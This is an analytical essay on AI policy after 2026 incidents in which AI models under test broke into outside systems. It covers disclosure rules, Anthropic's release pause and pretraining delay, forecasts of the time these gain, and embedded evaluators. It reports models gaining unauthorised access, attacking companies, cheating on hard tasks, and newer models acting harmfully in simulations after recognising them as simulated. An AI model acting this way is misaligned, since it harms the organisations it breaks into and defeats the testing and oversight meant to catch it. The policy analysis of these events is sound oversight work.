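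In Pew's June 2026 survey, taken just before the July disclosures, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. If Pew asks the same question again, the change from this baseline will show how much opinion moved. To isolate the effect of the incidents, pollsters would have had to ask identical questions just before and just after July 21, or tell a random half of their respondents about the break-ins before asking. The polls behind the three autumn findings did neither.

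### The warning-shot argument

Many people called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, which is a limited harm or near miss that leads people to guard against a larger one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if companies could not contain this one (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

Some people favour release partly because it might produce such warnings while models are still fairly weak. The 2026 incidents show that testing can produce them too. A warning shot lowers risk only if outsiders find out about it, society survives it and people learn the right lesson.

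The public might easily never have learned of these incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI did. The three organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed nothing, and Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that state laws had set the threshold for reporting too high. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the legislature's original version would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

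The harm was also small, partly by luck. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The first incident serious enough to frighten legislators might be one that society can't recover from. If Amodei's forecast is roughly right, the time between a harmless demonstration and a disaster could be under a year, and Australia's government does not expect to introduce its AI law until 2027.

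Whether people drew the right lesson is least certain. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but later decided that its models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones nobody wanted, to solve hard tasks. If the problem is security, companies need better-sealed test environments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that such environments were "notoriously insecure" and compared them unfavourably with the computers in nuclear plants, which are often not connected to the internet. But if the models will cheat whenever a task is hard enough, sealing the environments better will only delay further incidents.

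Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called in OpenAI's announcement for safety work "in the open" and broad access to AI for defenders everywhere, whereas Amodei concluded that companies should slow down. People could support either position before the incident, and the incident does not settle which is right.

In follow-up experiments, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the case involving Mythos 5. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about predicting how they would behave in a real network.

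Staff can also get used to small incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that this one looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when a researcher received an email from the model. Neither company's earlier experience prevented the summer's incidents.

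### Anthropic's steps of November 30

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could improve its successors, and slow frontier AI development as a whole. The essay also described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

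Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier"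 before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Some news reports treated the training delay and the release pause as the same thing. They affect the internal-public gap differently.

| Step | Effect on the public | Effect on Anthropic's staff | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
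| Release pause | New models arrive later | None directly | Widens it |
| Restricted internal use of one model | None directly | They can use the model less | Narrows it while the limits last |
| Pretraining delay | The next generation arrives later | The next generation arrives later | Delays its next increase |
| 14-day wait | None directly | Capabilities research gets each new model later | Slows its growth slightly |

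Suppose that customers have model A and staff have the stronger model B. Pausing the release of B for six weeks keeps the public one model behind for six weeks longer. If the company also delays the training of model C by six weeks, staff get C six weeks later too, so the gap ends up about as large as originally planned. If the release pause lasts three months but the training delay lasts only six weeks, staff will have C before the public has caught up as planned, and the gap will be wider by roughly six weeks of progress.

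The pause has no fixed end because it depends on the classifiers, and Anthropic can keep improving B through further training while C is delayed. The combined steps could therefore still widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against that outcome, though Anthropic did meet part of the essay's condition by also slowing some internal work.

The 14-day wait could do more if Anthropic were releasing models quickly. Releasing each model within the two weeks would give the public access before the model contributed to capabilities research, as a footnote to the same essay proposed. While releases are paused, the two weeks pass without the public seeing the model.

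### How much time the steps would gain

Lifland (2026) estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates are medians from the group's forecasting model, and each has a wide range.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
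| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland gives a single estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. A waiting period applies again to each new model, so its effects build up. The figures for 60 to 90 days also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

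Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only days. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost than that the world has gained time.

Investors did not seem worried about that cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that shares in Anthropic, which had just become a public company, rose by about 7% after the announcement. The rise is hard to interpret because unconfirmed rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

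### Criticism of Amodei's plan

Lifland considered the essay a step in the right direction but thought Amodei expected too much from a slowdown in one country. He thought making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wanted companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

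Amodei and Lifland also disagree about method. Amodei prefers to block new models until safety has improved enough, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap requires less judgement about whether a particular model is safe, which is an advantage while the science of assessing that risk is immature.

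Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the strategy behind the announcement. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing rivals to copy them. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". He also noted that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

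Others questioned whether the training delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. But outsiders cannot check any of this without access to the company's plans and computing records.

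### Whether disclosure and evaluators could replace release

Embedded evaluators might provide that access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

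Such evaluators can find problems that customers cannot. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so the millions of people using GPT-5.6 could not have discovered how the prototype behaved. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's monitoring might have seen the June 27 alert.

Seeing the alert might not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the test continue. An outsider with no stake in finishing the test might have judged it differently, but the agreements depend on the companies' consent, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation more frightening than the incident, which is a reason to doubt that invited investigators will always get what they need.

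Mandatory disclosure would help with a different problem, slow reporting. If a law had required companies to report any break-in by their models within 15 days of recording it, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare case by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have made the deadline August 15. But neither rule would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident, so a disclosure law would also need to make companies search their test records promptly. Those searches can be large, since Anthropic's three cases came from about one run in 23,500 and OpenAI had to look through billions of runs.

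Together, a reporting law and evaluators with legal authority could probably give officials better information about internal models than release does, but they would do less for the public. People could read that a model had attacked a company but could not try the model. Defenders and independent researchers would still have to work with weaker models. Reports also would not spread power beyond the companies and the officials who received them.

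Someone also has to decide what to do with the information. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports that power but expects people to dispute the judgements under any procedure, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.
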